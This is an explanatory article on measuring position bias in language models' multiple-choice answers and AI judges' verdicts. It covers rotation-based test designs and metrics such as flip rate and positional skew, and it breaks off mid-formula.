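# Position preference or content: measuring why a language model picks the answer position it does

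## Why a model picks one position over another

Position bias is a language model's tendency to choose an item because of where it appears in the input, regardless of what the item contains. Researchers study it mainly in multiple-choice questions, where the model picks one of several options, and in long inputs, where it draws its answer from one of several documents. A single answer can't show whether a model picked option C because it recognised the text as correct or because it favours the third position in any list.

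### How a question becomes an answer

One question in ARC-Easy, a collection of school science questions, is which type of energy a radiator gives off. The prompt lists the options (A. heat, B. light, C. solar, D. electrical) and ends with "Answer:". For any text, a language model computes how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) is as the next one. After "Answer:", most of the probability should go to the tokens A, B, C and D.

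A readout turns those probabilities into an answer. A common one, which Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) set out in *AnyJev Technical Report*, keeps only the probabilities of the option letters and divides each by their sum. Suppose A has 0.45, B 0.27, C 0.12 and D 0.06, with the last 0.10 spread over all other tokens. The letters sum to 0.90, so their shares become 0.50, 0.30, 0.13 and 0.07, and the answer is A. Other readouts take the letter from the final line of a full reply written by the model. The sum of the letter probabilities is also worth checking, because the top-ranked letters can look sensible even when the sum is close to zero. This happened when Zhang and colleagues ran gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, with a fault in the prompt format, and the option letters together received a probability of 0.000.

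To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce the letter beside it. Robinson and Wingate (2022) called this second skill symbol binding in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) found signs of both steps in two small models by training simple classifiers on the models' internal states. The classifiers could identify the winning option as soon as the model had processed the last option, but could identify its letter only shortly before the model answered. A preference unrelated to the question could enter at either step.

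Ok, Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, asked Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, the radiator question. With the options in the order above, it answered A, which is correct. They then moved every option down one place, with the last going to the top, and repeated this until heat had been in all four positions. The model answered A every time, so its next three answers were electrical, solar and light. Anyone who tested only the first order would have seen just the correct answer.

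### Slot, label and content

A slot is a position in the input for an option or document, such as first, second or last. A label is the symbol attached to an option, such as A or B. Content is the text of the option or document, wherever it appears. In the radiator question, "heat" is the content, A is its label, and first is its slot. Each label is normally tied to one slot, but an experimenter can separate them, for instance by lettering the list C, A, D, B.

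A position prior is a model's tendency to favour certain slots regardless of their content. A label prior is its tendency to favour certain labels regardless of the slot or content they mark. Both differ from the content response, which is how far a model's choice follows an item when the item moves.

A model can have all of these at once, and Phi-3-mini does. Its answer did not follow heat at all, but its probabilities did. In the three later orders, heat had probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.32, while the option at A had 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68. The other two options got almost nothing, so the model was responding to content, but its preference for position A was stronger.

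We can picture the model as scoring each option and picking the one with the highest score. Part of the score comes from the option's content, part from its slot and part from its label. The rest comes from interactions, where a slot's effect depends on the options in it or next to it. Suppose the first slot adds one point. If the correct option leads by three points on content, it wins in any order. If it leads by only half a point, it wins in the first slot but can lose in any other.

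If this explanation is right, order should matter most when the model is least sure, and it does. In *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) tested Laya, a model that scores options without writing text, on 951 questions, each with its options in several orders. Laya's answer changed on 54% of the questions in its least confident third and 8% in its most confident third. Ok and colleagues found the same across 41 open models and 12 benchmarks. The more accurate a model was, the less often reordering changed its choices.

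Treating a score as the sum of a content part and a slot part is only an approximation. Zhang and colleagues point out that if the score were only this sum, averaging its logarithms over orders that put every option in every slot once would cancel the slot part exactly, and reversing the list would change nothing. They tried this with eleven models on two tasks with 20 options. Reversal changed about 33% of answers on each task before averaging, and still changed 14% on one and 18% on the other afterwards. The remaining changes must come from interactions, and one likely source is attention, the mechanism through which the options in a prompt influence one another.

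Training is one source of a position prior. Laya's standard training scripts show the options in the order the question lists them, and its developers warn that the model can learn a position prior that way. When Khan and L trained it further on 2,818 examples with the options shuffled, the share of questions on which order changed the answer fell from 25.8% to 7.2%. Training on the same examples without shuffling reduced it only to 11.4%. A different input layout, which gives every option the same position numbers and stops the options attending to one another, reduced it to 0.5%. For this model, the order of the options in the training examples explains some of the effect, and the input layout explains much of the rest. It is not yet known how far this carries over to models that write text.

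### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical models take a test of four-option questions. Both know the answers to 40% of the questions, and they pick the correct option on those whatever its position. On the other 60%, Model X guesses evenly among the four options and Model Y always picks A.

Before the experimenter moves the correct answers, they are spread evenly over the four positions, and X and Y both score 55%. Each model can answer 40% of the questions. X guesses on the other 60% and gets a quarter of them right, which adds 15 points. Y picks A on the other 60% and gains the same 15 points, because A is correct for a quarter of them.

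| Where the correct answers stand | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly over A, B, C and D | 55% | 55% |
| All at A | 55% | 100% |
| All at D | 55% | 40% |

Y has a perfect score in the second row and knows no more than it did in the first.

A score from one ordering is therefore not enough to distinguish X from Y. Counting how often each model chooses each letter helps a little, since Y chooses A 70% of the time and X 25% when the correct answers are spread evenly across positions. But a third model with no position prior could give exactly Y's answers in that ordering if the options it favors for their content happen to be at A on the same questions. When the options are reordered, the third model follows the content to its new position, while Y keeps choosing A. Researchers use this difference to measure position preference, counting how often the chosen content changes (the flip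 rate) and how unevenly the changing answers are distributed across positions (the positional skew).

A real model has behaved much like Model Y. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes a test in which models saw the answer options for Ukrainian legal exam questions but not the questions. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, scored 29.2%, above the 25% expected by chance. It answered A on 92% of the items, and A was correct on 29% of them, so its position preference alone would have produced a score of 28.7%. GPT-5.6 scored 51.5% on the same items while spreading its answers almost evenly across positions, so it was using information in the options. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed both effects. It chose D 42% of the time, and its position preference alone would have produced a score of 23.8%, but it scored 32.0%. Finding a strong position preference in a model therefore doesn't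 rule out a real response to content, or the reverse.

### What depends on the difference

The problem became widely known in 2023. In *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) reordered the options for GPT-4 and InstructGPT on five benchmarks, using the known answers to find the orders that helped and hurt most. The gap between the best and worst results ranged from about 13 to 75 percentage points. They suspected that position tips the choice when a model is unsure between its top two or three options. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that all 20 models they tested preferred certain option letters. On 1,000 questions with the correct answers divided equally among the letters, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. Its accuracy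 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, was 53.1% in the original order, 68.2% with every correct answer at A and 41.2% with every one at D. With the answers at A, it overtook GPT-3.5-turbo, which had led it by 14 points in the original order. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues attributed the preference mainly to the letters and less to their positions, but not all later tests with other labels support this.

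Those models are long out of date, and the effect is smaller in the strongest newer ones. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on MMLU with newer models. Moving the correct answer from letter to letter changed the accuracy of the small Qwen3-1.7B by as much as 56.9 points under one style of prompt. For GPT-5.2, the change was between 2.2 and 8.1 points in English, depending on the prompt, but reached 20.8 in Chinese. Models that reason at length before answering were nearly unaffected.

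A model's benchmark score can be inflated if its position prior happens to match the answer key. Keys are often uneven, as the legal exam shows, and they may become more so as models write more of the tests. *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) shows that Llama models writing multiple-choice questions often put the correct answer at A, that Qwen3 and DeepSeek models tend towards B, and that nearly all of them underuse D. Position preference also distorts rankings, even when the key is fair on average. Ok and colleagues compared open models on questions with at least three options and found that about 15% of model pairs changed places on a benchmark as the options rotated.

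AI judges, which read two answers and say which is better, have the same problem. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, noticed that CALM, a benchmark for finding biases in such judges, always showed the better answer first. A judge that simply preferred the first answer would have looked accurate, as Model Y does when every correct answer is at A. The researchers put the better answer first in only half the items, then swapped the answers to see which verdicts changed. The general-purpose models of 2026 changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed when the same prompt was run twice. Two models from 2024 had changed 37 and 21. The paper also tested eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer and write no text. These are the cheap judges that developers are now most tempted to use in bulk.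 All eight showed a clear position bias, and the worst changed 24 verdicts in 100.

A preference for one position can also be mistaken for moderate values. Some researchers test a model's values by giving it a dilemma with two sides, showing each side under both letters, and counting how often the model picks each side. A model that always picks the same letter will pick each side exactly 50% of the time, so it looks moderate and the average hides its bias. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) found this in practice. The three models whose values looked most moderate, one each from the Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and DeepSeek lines, were also the three most fixed on one letter.

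When a model answers from documents, a search system usually lists the best match first, so a model that relies on the first document may be responding to its relevance or its position. There is no reason to ask which while the search works well, but the difference matters when the search ranks a poor document first. A position preference can also arise after the search, when the model chooses an answer. *PageRecall* (2026) describes a system that answered multiple-choice questions from research papers with an unremarkable accuracy of 84%. Over 50 questions, it chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times. Correcting its choice of papers did not change those counts, which placed the cause in the answering step. Because the options were tested in only one order, the results could not show whether the system favored the letter D or the last position in the list.

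## Moving the correct item through every slot

An experimenter who knows the correct answer to a question can put it in each slot in turn and see whether the model's choice follows it. The wording of the question and options stays the same, so if the chosen content changes, the cause is either the order or chance. The experimenter chooses the questions, builds the orderings, fixes the prompt and the method for reading the model's answer, runs every question in every ordering, and translates each chosen slot back into the content it held.

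### Preparing and running the test

The correct answer can be moved through every slot only if it stays correct in each one, and "all of the above" makes no sense at the top of a list. In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) found options of this kind in 78 of 1,140 MMLU questions. Such an option was the correct answer in 41 questions, and in 37 of those it was at D. They also had GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, score each option without seeing the others, so that order could not affect the result. Its accuracy on questions with the answer at D was 77.4%, and rose to 82.6% when they excluded the "all of the above" questions. Part of the apparent difficulty of slot D therefore came from the questions whose answers are there in MMLU. Moving the correct answer avoids this problem because every question then counts once towards every slot.

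Other questions have two defensible answers, and a model may switch between them in any test. In *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models*, Lelièvre, Waldock and colleagues (2025) inspected the roughly 10% of questions from Chilean teacher exams that most of 36 models got wrong, and removed those with bad grammar or several possible answers.

Question difficulty also affects whether position bias can be detected. *Bits or permutations?* (Khan, Logesh and Misri, 2026) cites a study by Tamba that ran every ordering on four commercial models and could detect position bias statistically only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. A model that can answer nearly every question will rarely choose by position.

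The prompt, including any solved examples, must stay the same in every ordering because it can change the result a great deal. Li and colleagues measured the 56.9-point swing in Qwen3-1.7B using a prompt with five solved examples. The swing fell to 15.3 points without the examples, and to 5.1 when they also asked the model to think step by step. They suspect that the examples introduced their own bias, since the correct answers in them may be unevenly spread across the letters. A result therefore applies only to the combination of model and prompt tested.

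If the model writes out its answer, a program has to find the letter in the reply. Lelièvre and colleagues' first program missed letters in badly formatted replies and so scored small models too low. They rewrote it to accept forms such as "Correct Answer: A", and dropped any model that still gave unreadable replies to more than 5% of the questions. Hanna and Feng report accuracy both with unreadable replies counted as wrong and with them left out. Checking whether these replies cluster in one ordering is also useful, because a formatting failure there would look like a position effect.

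The last step is to turn slots back into content. Ok and colleagues number the options and the slots from 0, so that slot 0 is A and slot 3 is D. With K options, a rotation by s places puts option j in slot

(j + s) mod K,

where "mod K" means that the count starts again at 0 after the last slot. To go back, we subtract: the chosen option is (slot − s) mod K. Suppose a model answers C, which is slot 2, after a rotation by three places. Then 2 − 3 = −1, which wraps round to 3, so the model chose the option that originally stood fourth. A model that keeps to one option through all four rotations therefore gives four different letters.

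### Which orderings to run

Two options can be reordered in only one way, but with three or more, the experimenter has to choose which orders to test. The designs differ in how much compute they need and in what they leave unchanged.

| Design | Runs per question, 4 options | Runs per question, 10 options | Does every option visit every slot equally often? | Neighbouring options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
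| Swap the correct item with the occupant of the target slot | 4 | 10 | Only the correct one does | Change only around the swapped pair |
| All rotations | 4 | 10 | Yes | Stay together, in the same order |
| Rotations of the list and of its reverse | 8 | 20 | Yes | Stay together, in both orders |
| Random orderings | Any number | Any number | Only on average | Vary |
| All orderings | 24 | 3,628,800 | Yes | Vary fully |

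Lelièvre and colleagues made four versions of a test of 899 questions, with the correct answer at A, B, C and D in turn. In each version, they swapped the correct answer with whichever option was in the target slot and left the other two in place. This barely changes the order, which is its appeal, but it also means that the wrong options hardly move. If the options are 1, 2, 3 and 4, with 1 correct, the four versions are 1234, 2134, 3214 and 4231, and option 3 is third in three of them. A model that often picks the third slot may therefore favour either the slot or option 3.

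Rotation removes that doubt and takes the same amount of compute. In the orderings 1234, 4123, 3412 and 2341, each option appears once in each slot, so a preference for a slot helps every option equally. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) applies the same principle to AI judges that pick a score from a list. Swapping the answers balances a comparison of two, but a list of scores needs a set of orderings in which each score appears equally often in each position. The study used a set in which each score appears in each position exactly twice.

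Rotation cannot reveal an effect of neighbouring options. Option 2 comes straight after option 1 in three of the four rotations. If the two are nearly alike, and the model tends to skip option 2 when it has just read option 1, it will skip option 2 in most of the orderings, and this will look like a judgement on option 2's content. Khan and colleagues added the rotations of the reversed list, which also put option 1 straight after option 2, but options 1 and 3 are still never next to each other in any of the eight orders, and neither are options 2 and 4. The other 16 possible orders all place at least one of those pairs side by side.

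Ok and colleagues ran eight open models on four benchmarks in all 24 orders, which lets us estimate how much this matters. Of the questions whose answer stayed the same under rotation, about one in ten had an answer that changed under another set of four orders that also put every option in every slot once. An experimenter who worries about neighbours can replace rotation, without adding runs, with the orders 1243, 2314, 3421 and 4132, which put every option in every slot once and directly after every other option once.

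Random orderings vary which options are next to each other, but they don't guarantee that each option appears equally often in every slot. If we draw four orders of four options independently, a given option appears in all four slots only about 9% of the time. An option that the model picks for its content may appear at A twice, which inflates the measured preference for A. Random orderings are still often the practical choice for long lists. In the Laya study, Khan and L drew six orders for their 12-option questions and used the same six for every question and every model.

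Testing every ordering is thorough but takes many runs even for short lists. The 1,140 MMLU questions that Hanna and Feng used need 4,560 runs with rotations and 27,360 with every ordering. When runs are limited, dropping questions is usually better than dropping slots. For their tests in languages other than English, Li and colleagues took 25 questions from each of 57 subjects and kept all four positions, for a total of 5,700 runs per language. They had first checked in English that the smaller sample gave results consistent with the full benchmark.

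In every design in the table, the letters stay in alphabetical order down the page, so moving an answer changes both its letter and its slot. Lelièvre and colleagues found that some models avoided the correct answer when it was at D, and they point out that their test cannot show whether the models avoid the letter D or the fourth slot.

### Correct slot against chosen slot

A simple table can show the answers, with one row for each slot the correct item occupies and one column for each slot the model chose. The table below covers Models X and Y from the previous section. Both choose the correct item based on its content in 40% of the questions. On the rest, X picks each slot equally often and Y picks A.

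| Model | Correct answer at | Chose A | Chose B | Chose C | Chose D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A | **55%** | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| X | B | 15% | **55%** | 15% | 15% |
| X | C | 15% | 15% | **55%** | 15% |
| X | D | 15% | 15% | 15% | **55%** |
| Y | A | **100%** | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Y | B | 60% | **40%** | 0% | 0% |
| Y | C | 60% | 0% | **40%** | 0% |
| Y | D | 60% | 0% | 0% | **40%** |

The bold diagonal shows the correct answers. High values along it mean that the model's choice follows the correct item from slot to slot, which is the content response. If a column has high values in every row, like Y's column A, the model picks that slot whatever it holds.

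Some of the accuracy on the diagonal is luck, though, and the rest of each column shows how much. X picks B 55% of the time when the correct answer is there and 15% of the time when it isn't, a difference of 40 points. Y picks A 100% of the time when the correct answer is there and 60% when it isn't, also a difference of 40 points. It picks each of the other slots 40% of the time when the correct answer is there and never when it isn't. The two models therefore respond equally to content at every slot, although their accuracies by slot are very different.

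The table doesn't distinguish between wrong options, so a model that keeps choosing the same wrong option wherever it appears can look like one that guesses. Telling them apart requires mapping each chosen slot back to the option it held. Rotation can also create a misleading pattern if the most tempting wrong option comes right after the correct one in the original list. It then follows the correct one in every rotation, or moves to the top when the correct one is last. The model's mistakes cluster beside the diagonal, which looks like confusion between neighbouring slots.

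Radha and Goktas (2025), in *On the Reasoning Capacity of AI Models and How to Quantify It*, avoided this by placing the wrong options at random. They tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on the 198 very hard science questions of GPQA-Diamond. They ran 100 trials for each question, put the correct answer in each of the four slots, and asked for an answer without reasoning. Accuracy was about 43% when the correct answer was at A and 23.5% when it was at D.

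They then tabulated the wrong answers by the slot of the correct one. Whichever other slot held the correct answer, the model wrongly chose D less than 15% of the time. It wrongly chose each of the other slots about 20% to 25% of the time. The model was therefore avoiding D in general, which is consistent with its low accuracy when D was correct. Content still had some influence, because the model chose D more often when D was right (23.5%) than when D was wrong. Without that comparison, the 23.5% accuracy could suggest that the model knew nothing when the answer was at D, since guessing would give 25%.

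Radha and Goktas also noticed that the model's wrong answers fell slightly more often in the slots next to the correct one, mainly when the correct answer was at A or B. Because they shuffled the wrong options, this can't be due to one tempting option that always sat next to the correct answer. The tendency is small and was seen in one model on one benchmark.

### A question answered A four times

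The same analysis works on a single question if the experimenter records the probability of each answer letter as well as the letter chosen. Khan and colleagues tested Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, before and after compressing it. They stored each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate. One question asked which items would be most useful at home during a power failure.

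| Order | Slot A | Slot B | Slot C | Slot D | 4-bit model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | flashlights and extra batteries | hats and sunscreen | raincoats and umbrellas | insect spray and jackets | A, flashlights |
| 2 | hats and sunscreen | raincoats and umbrellas | insect spray and jackets | flashlights and extra batteries | A, hats |
| 3 | raincoats and umbrellas | insect spray and jackets | flashlights and extra batteries | hats and sunscreen | A, raincoats |
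| 4 | insect spray and jackets | flashlights and extra batteries | hats and sunscreen | raincoats and umbrellas | A, insect spray |

The uncompressed model chose the flashlights in all four orders. The 4-bit model answered A every time, as Phi-3-mini did with the radiator question, so it was right only when the flashlights were in slot A. Its answers alone gave no evidence that it knew what to do in a power failure.

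Khan and colleagues averaged the probability the model gave each option across the four orders. The flashlights averaged 0.38 and the next option 0.24.

For example, suppose the flashlights get 0.62 at A and 0.30 in each of the other three orders. Their average is (0.62 + 3 × 0.30) / 4 = 0.38. In those three orders, whatever is at A gets 0.48 and wins. But each wrong option is at A only once and gets little elsewhere, so its average is about 0.21. The flashlights are also at A only once, so their higher average comes from the model's response to them and not from a fixed bonus for the slot.

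Khan and colleagues picked this question because it was the first short one that the uncompressed model got right in all eight of their orders, that the 4-bit model got wrong in at least five, and that averaging corrected. It therefore illustrates what can happen and is not a typical case. The 4-bit model did commonly favor A, though, choosing it 78% of the time over 1,200 questions.

A 3-bit version of the same model answered A 87% of the time, so its answer letters would look much like the 4-bit version's. But when its probabilities were averaged over four orders of the options, it was right on only 26% of the questions, about what guessing gives. A model that always answers A may be responding weakly to content or not at all, and the averaged probabilities help to tell which.

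### How many orderings an audit needs

Many audits try the original order and one other. To measure what this misses, Khan and L took the questions on which Laya's answer changed in at least one of the orderings they ran, and measured how many of them a smaller number of random orderings would have exposed.

| Options per question | Orderings run in full | Exposed by two | Exposed by four |
|---|---|---|---|
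| 3 | 3 | 77% | – |
| 5 | 5 | 56% | 92% |
| 12 | 6 | 48% | 82% |

Testing only two orderings misses many unstable answers because most of them don't change with every reordering. Suppose a model gives the same answer to a three-option question in two orders and a different answer in a third. Of the three possible pairs of orders, one shows no change. With more options and more orders, more pairs can miss the change.

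Even these percentages overstate how many unstable questions a few orderings catch, because a question counts as unstable only if its answer changed in the orderings that Khan and L ran. For 12 options, they first ran six of about 479 million possible orderings. When they ran 24, the share of questions found to be unstable rose from 26.7% to 35.2%. Two orderings would have caught 48% of the unstable questions found with six. That is about 13% of all the questions, and little more than a third of those now known to be unstable.

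Rotations come closer to the result from all orders when the list is short. In the data of Ok and colleagues, 37.7% of questions changed their answer under the four rotations, 35.7% under four random orders, and 47.2% under all 24 orders. The rotations missed a fair number of unstable questions but ranked the combinations of model and benchmark almost exactly as the full set did. Goliakova, Renard and colleagues (2025), in *Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks*, tested ten small models on 17 tasks and also found that the share of answers that changed under K rotations, or under K random orders, closely tracked the share under all K! orders. The relationship was much weaker with two random orders.

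The number of orders to run therefore depends on the claim. K rotations are usually enough to compare accuracy across slots or to compare models' sensitivity to order. They are not enough to show that a particular answer is stable, because about one in ten answers that stay the same under rotation change in some other balanced set of orders. A sensible compromise is to run rotations on every question and all 24 orders on a sample, which shows how much instability the rotations miss.

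The number of questions also matters, especially with better models. On ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions, Hanna and Feng found that rotation changed 6.1% of GPT-4.1 mini's answers and 8.4% of Claude Haiku 4.5's. At 6.1%, the full set of 1,172 questions gives about 71 unstable questions, enough to study which positions the answers move to, while a set of 100 would give only about six.

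### Running the same ordering again

Models often pick their words partly at random, so an answer can change even when the prompt doesn't. Setting the temperature to 0 reduces this variation by making the model always pick the most probable token, but commercial services can still return different answers to the same prompt. Unless the experimenter also repeats one ordering unchanged, the test will count these random changes as effects of order.

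Lelièvre and colleagues ran their 899 questions 20 times in the same order on eight models. The standard deviation of accuracy across runs was at most 0.43 percentage points for each model. Random variation is therefore very unlikely to explain a drop of several points on such a test when the correct answers move to D.

Accuracy can stay the same between two runs even when many answers change. For example, if 30 answers go from right to wrong and 30 others go from wrong to right, 60 answers have changed with no effect on accuracy. To judge how many answers change because of the order, the experimenter has to repeat the test with the order fixed and count, question by question, how many answers still change.

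The number of times one ordering is repeated should also match the number of orderings tested. Suppose a model has no position preference, but on 10% of the questions it picks at random between two equally likely options. On each of those questions, the chance that it picks the same option in all four runs is 1 in 8, so its answer will change on 8.75% of all questions. In a test with four rotations, 8.75% of answers would therefore appear sensitive to order, when none are. Running one ordering twice would give a random rate of only 5%, and the remaining 3.75 points would look like an effect of position. Running it four times gives a random rate of 8.75%, which accounts for all the changes.

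The control takes as much compute as the rotations, but the experimenter can run it on a random subset of the questions. It is hardly needed when the experimenter runs the model locally and reads the answer from its letter probabilities, as in the power-failure example. This method involves no random sampling, so a single rerun is enough to confirm that the answers stay the same.

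## Turning the answers into measurements

After a full set of rotations, the experimenter knows which content the model chose each time and which slot held that content. The simplest summary is how unevenly the answers fall over the slots. Ok and colleagues proved that under balanced orderings, this unevenness equals how often the chosen content changes multiplied by how strongly the changing answers favour certain slots.

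### Splitting the unevenness in two

Take N questions with K options each, and run each question in all K rotations. Let f(r) be the share of all NK answers that fall on slot r. A model with no position preference should have a share of 1/K at every slot. The pooled standard deviation (pooled SD) measures how far the shares are from that:

pooled SD = √[ (1/K) × Σ (f(r) − 1/K)² ], summed over the K slots.

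On some questions the model chooses the same content in every rotation. That option appears in each slot once over the K rotations, so the model picks each slot once, whether the option is right or wrong. Such questions therefore cannot make the shares uneven.

Only the questions that flip can do that. Let F be the flip rate and g(r) the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on slot r. The stable questions are a fraction 1 − F of the total and put 1/K of their answers on each slot, so

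f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r).

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K).

The deviation at every slot is F times the deviation among the flipping questions. A standard deviation scales in the same way, so

pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew,

where the positional skew is the standard deviation of g over the slots. Neither factor requires the answer key.

The proof requires every option, not just the correct one, to appear in every slot equally often. In the swapping design from the previous section, option 3 was third in three of the four orders, so a model that always chose it would seem to favour slot C even though it never flipped. Ok and colleagues checked this on eight models they had run in all 24 orders. With four orders that balanced only the correct option, the pooled SD typically differed from the product of the two factors by 7%. With four random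 orders, it differed by about a sixth. An experimenter with only such orders can still recover the exact identity by calculating how much unevenness the stable questions add and subtracting it.

Models X and Y from the first section show why both factors matter. Y always picks A on the 60% of questions it can't solve. Each rotation puts a different option at A, so all of these questions flip and Y's flip rate is 0.60. Y's answers to these questions are all A, so their skew is √[(0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4] = 0.433. Multiplying the flip rate by the skew gives 0.26, which is also the skew of Y's overall shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%.

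X guesses afresh each time. Four independent guesses all land on the same option with probability 4 × (1/4)⁴ = 1/64, so X flips on 0.60 × 63/64 = 0.59 of the questions. Its guesses spread evenly over the slots, so its expected skew is 0, though chance would produce a skew of about 0.009 in a test of 1,000 questions. The two models' flip rates are almost equal, and only the skew distinguishes X from the model that always picks A.

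### What the two factors track in real models

Ok and colleagues measured flip rate and positional skew for 446 model-benchmark pairs, covering 41 open models and 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options per question. Across these pairs, the rank correlation with accuracy was −0.95 for flip rate but only −0.33 for positional skew. Both measurements were stable. When the researchers split each benchmark's questions into random halves, the pairs ranked almost identically on the two halves, with correlations of 0.99 for flip rate and 0.91 for skew.

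Flips happen mostly where the model's two leading options have similar probabilities. If we draw one flipping question and one stable question at random from the same test, the flipping one has the smaller gap between those two probabilities about 85% of the time. Accuracy doesn't explain all of this, because flipping questions also tend to have smaller gaps than stable ones among the questions the model got wrong in every order.

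Ok and colleagues estimated each model's preference for particular letters on 5% of the questions and measured the skew on the rest. Models with a more uneven preference had a larger skew, and the answers that changed leaned towards the letters each model was estimated to prefer. Dividing out the estimated preference lowered the skew but hardly changed the flip rate. But rotation moves letters and slots together, so these results don't show which of the two the models favour.

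The pooled SD alone can mislead because different behaviour can produce the same value. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct on PIQA, a two-option test of everyday physical reasoning, has nearly the same pooled SD as the much smaller Llama-3.2-3B on LogiQA, a test of logic. The large model flips rarely but with a strong lean, while the small one flips often with a mild lean. Ok and colleagues also compared base models with the versions their developers had trained further to follow instructions. When the pooled SD and the flip rate both showed statistically clear changes, they moved in opposite directions in about one comparison in six.

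### Accuracy limits how many questions can flip

A question that flips has at least two different answers, and only one option is correct, so at least one of the answers is wrong. If A is the accuracy averaged over all orders, the test contains NK(1 − A) wrong answers, and there can't be more flipping questions than that. Dividing by N gives

flip rate ≤ K(1 − A).

Suppose a model answers 1,000 four-option questions four times each and gets 98% of the 4,000 answers right. The other 80 answers are wrong. If each belongs to a different question, 80 questions can flip, so the flip rate can't exceed 8%. At the same accuracy, the limit is 4% with two options and 20% with ten. With four options and an accuracy of 75% or less, the formula gives 100% or more, so it sets no limit.

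The cap alone might explain the correlation of −0.95. Ok and colleagues tested this on the four-option results where the cap set no limit, and still found a correlation of −0.88. Where the cap did apply, they divided each flip rate by its maximum, and the result no longer had a clear relationship with accuracy among tests with the same number of options. The link between accuracy and stability is therefore real for weaker models, but for a model near the top of a benchmark, a low flip rate may add little information beyond its accuracy.

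A low flip rate does not guarantee high accuracy. A model that chooses the same wrong option every time has a flip rate of zero, so reports need to give both numbers.

### Other ways to summarise the answers

Researchers use several other measures, and each misses something. The table adds a Model Z to the earlier two. Like X and Y, Z picks the correct answer in every order on 40% of the questions. On each remaining question it picks the same slot in every order, but the slot varies from question to question, and each of the four is equally common.

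| Measure, over four rotations | Uses the answer key? | Model X | Model Y | Model Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Flip rate | No | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Positional skew | No | 0 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Pooled SD | No | 0 | 0.26 | 0 |
| Total variation distance | No | 0 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Mean entropy per question | No | 0.79 bits | 1.20 bits | 1.20 bits |
| Same-slot share | No | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
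| Placement range | Yes | 0 | 60 points | 0 |
| RStd | Yes | 0 | 26 points | 0 |

The placement range is the difference between the model's accuracy with the correct item in the model's best slot and its accuracy with the correct item in its worst slot. It measures how much a score could change if someone moved all the correct answers. The model gets a stable question right at every slot or wrong at every slot, so only flipping questions contribute, and the range can never exceed the flip rate.

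Zheng and colleagues introduced RStd, the standard deviation of the same accuracies. They considered counting how often a model picks each letter, but an uneven answer key shifts those counts even when the model has no preference. They therefore used recall, the share of questions with a given correct letter on which the model picks that letter. In their table of moved answers, GPT-3.5-turbo has an accuracy of 65.3% at A, 68.5% at B, 74.2% at C and 60.9% at D, for a placement range of 13.3 points and an RStd of 4.8. They reported an RStd of 5.5 from the original order alone.

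When each question is asked in only one order, the recalls for A and D come from different questions. *Look at the Text* (2024), a study of how models answer multiple-choice questions in full sentences, points out that using RStd then assumes the correct answers are placed at random. If the questions with their answer at D are harder, as some are in MMLU, RStd counts the difficulty as bias. Rotating the correct answer through every position avoids this, because the recalls then come from the same questions.

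Neither the placement range nor RStd can detect a change from one wrong option to another. In tests by Khan and colleagues, 34% of the changes in Qwen3-0.6B's answers were from one wrong option to another, rising to 45% after the model was compressed to 4 bits. An example from Ok and colleagues shows how much the measures can differ. Over four rotations of one question, a model chooses options 1, 2, 1 and 2, and its answers fall twice on slot A and twice on slot C. If option 1 is correct, the model is right when that option is in slot A or C and wrong when it is in B or D, which gives the largest possible placement range. If option 3 is correct, the model is always wrong and the range is zero. The flip rate and the skew are the same in both cases.

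Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between f(r) and 1/K. It equals the share of answers that would have to move to another slot to make the distribution even, so it is easier to interpret than a standard deviation. Y puts 70% of its answers on A, 45 points more than an even share, so its distance is 0.45. Ok and colleagues proved that this distance also splits into the flip rate and a factor for the lean of the flipping questions. The distance can therefore be small even when many answers flip. Khan and L found that Laya changed its answer on 25.8% of questions, but its distance from an even distribution was only 0.09 on three-option questions and 0.07 on 12-option questions.

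Khan and colleagues call the same distance "slot skew" and treat it as one of the two factors in the identity. But they calculate it over all answers, so it already includes the flip rate. The two factors can still be separated using their published numbers. Compressing Qwen3-0.6B from 16 to 4 bits raised the distance from 0.146 to 0.526 and the share of questions that changed in at least one of eight orders from 76.9% to 92.9%. Dividing the distance by this share gives the lean of the flipping questions, which rose from 0.19 to 0.57. Most of the rise in distance therefore came from a stronger lean towards one slot, and only a little from extra flips.

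"Flip rate" also has more than one meaning. Khan and colleagues use it for the share of pairs of orders in which the chosen option differs, which was 42% for the uncompressed model. In the same set of answers, the model changed its choice at least once on 76.9% of questions. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the definition and the number of orders match.

*Look at the Text* measures stability with entropy. The experimenter shuffles the options of one question several times and computes

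H = −Σ P(i) × log₂ P(i),

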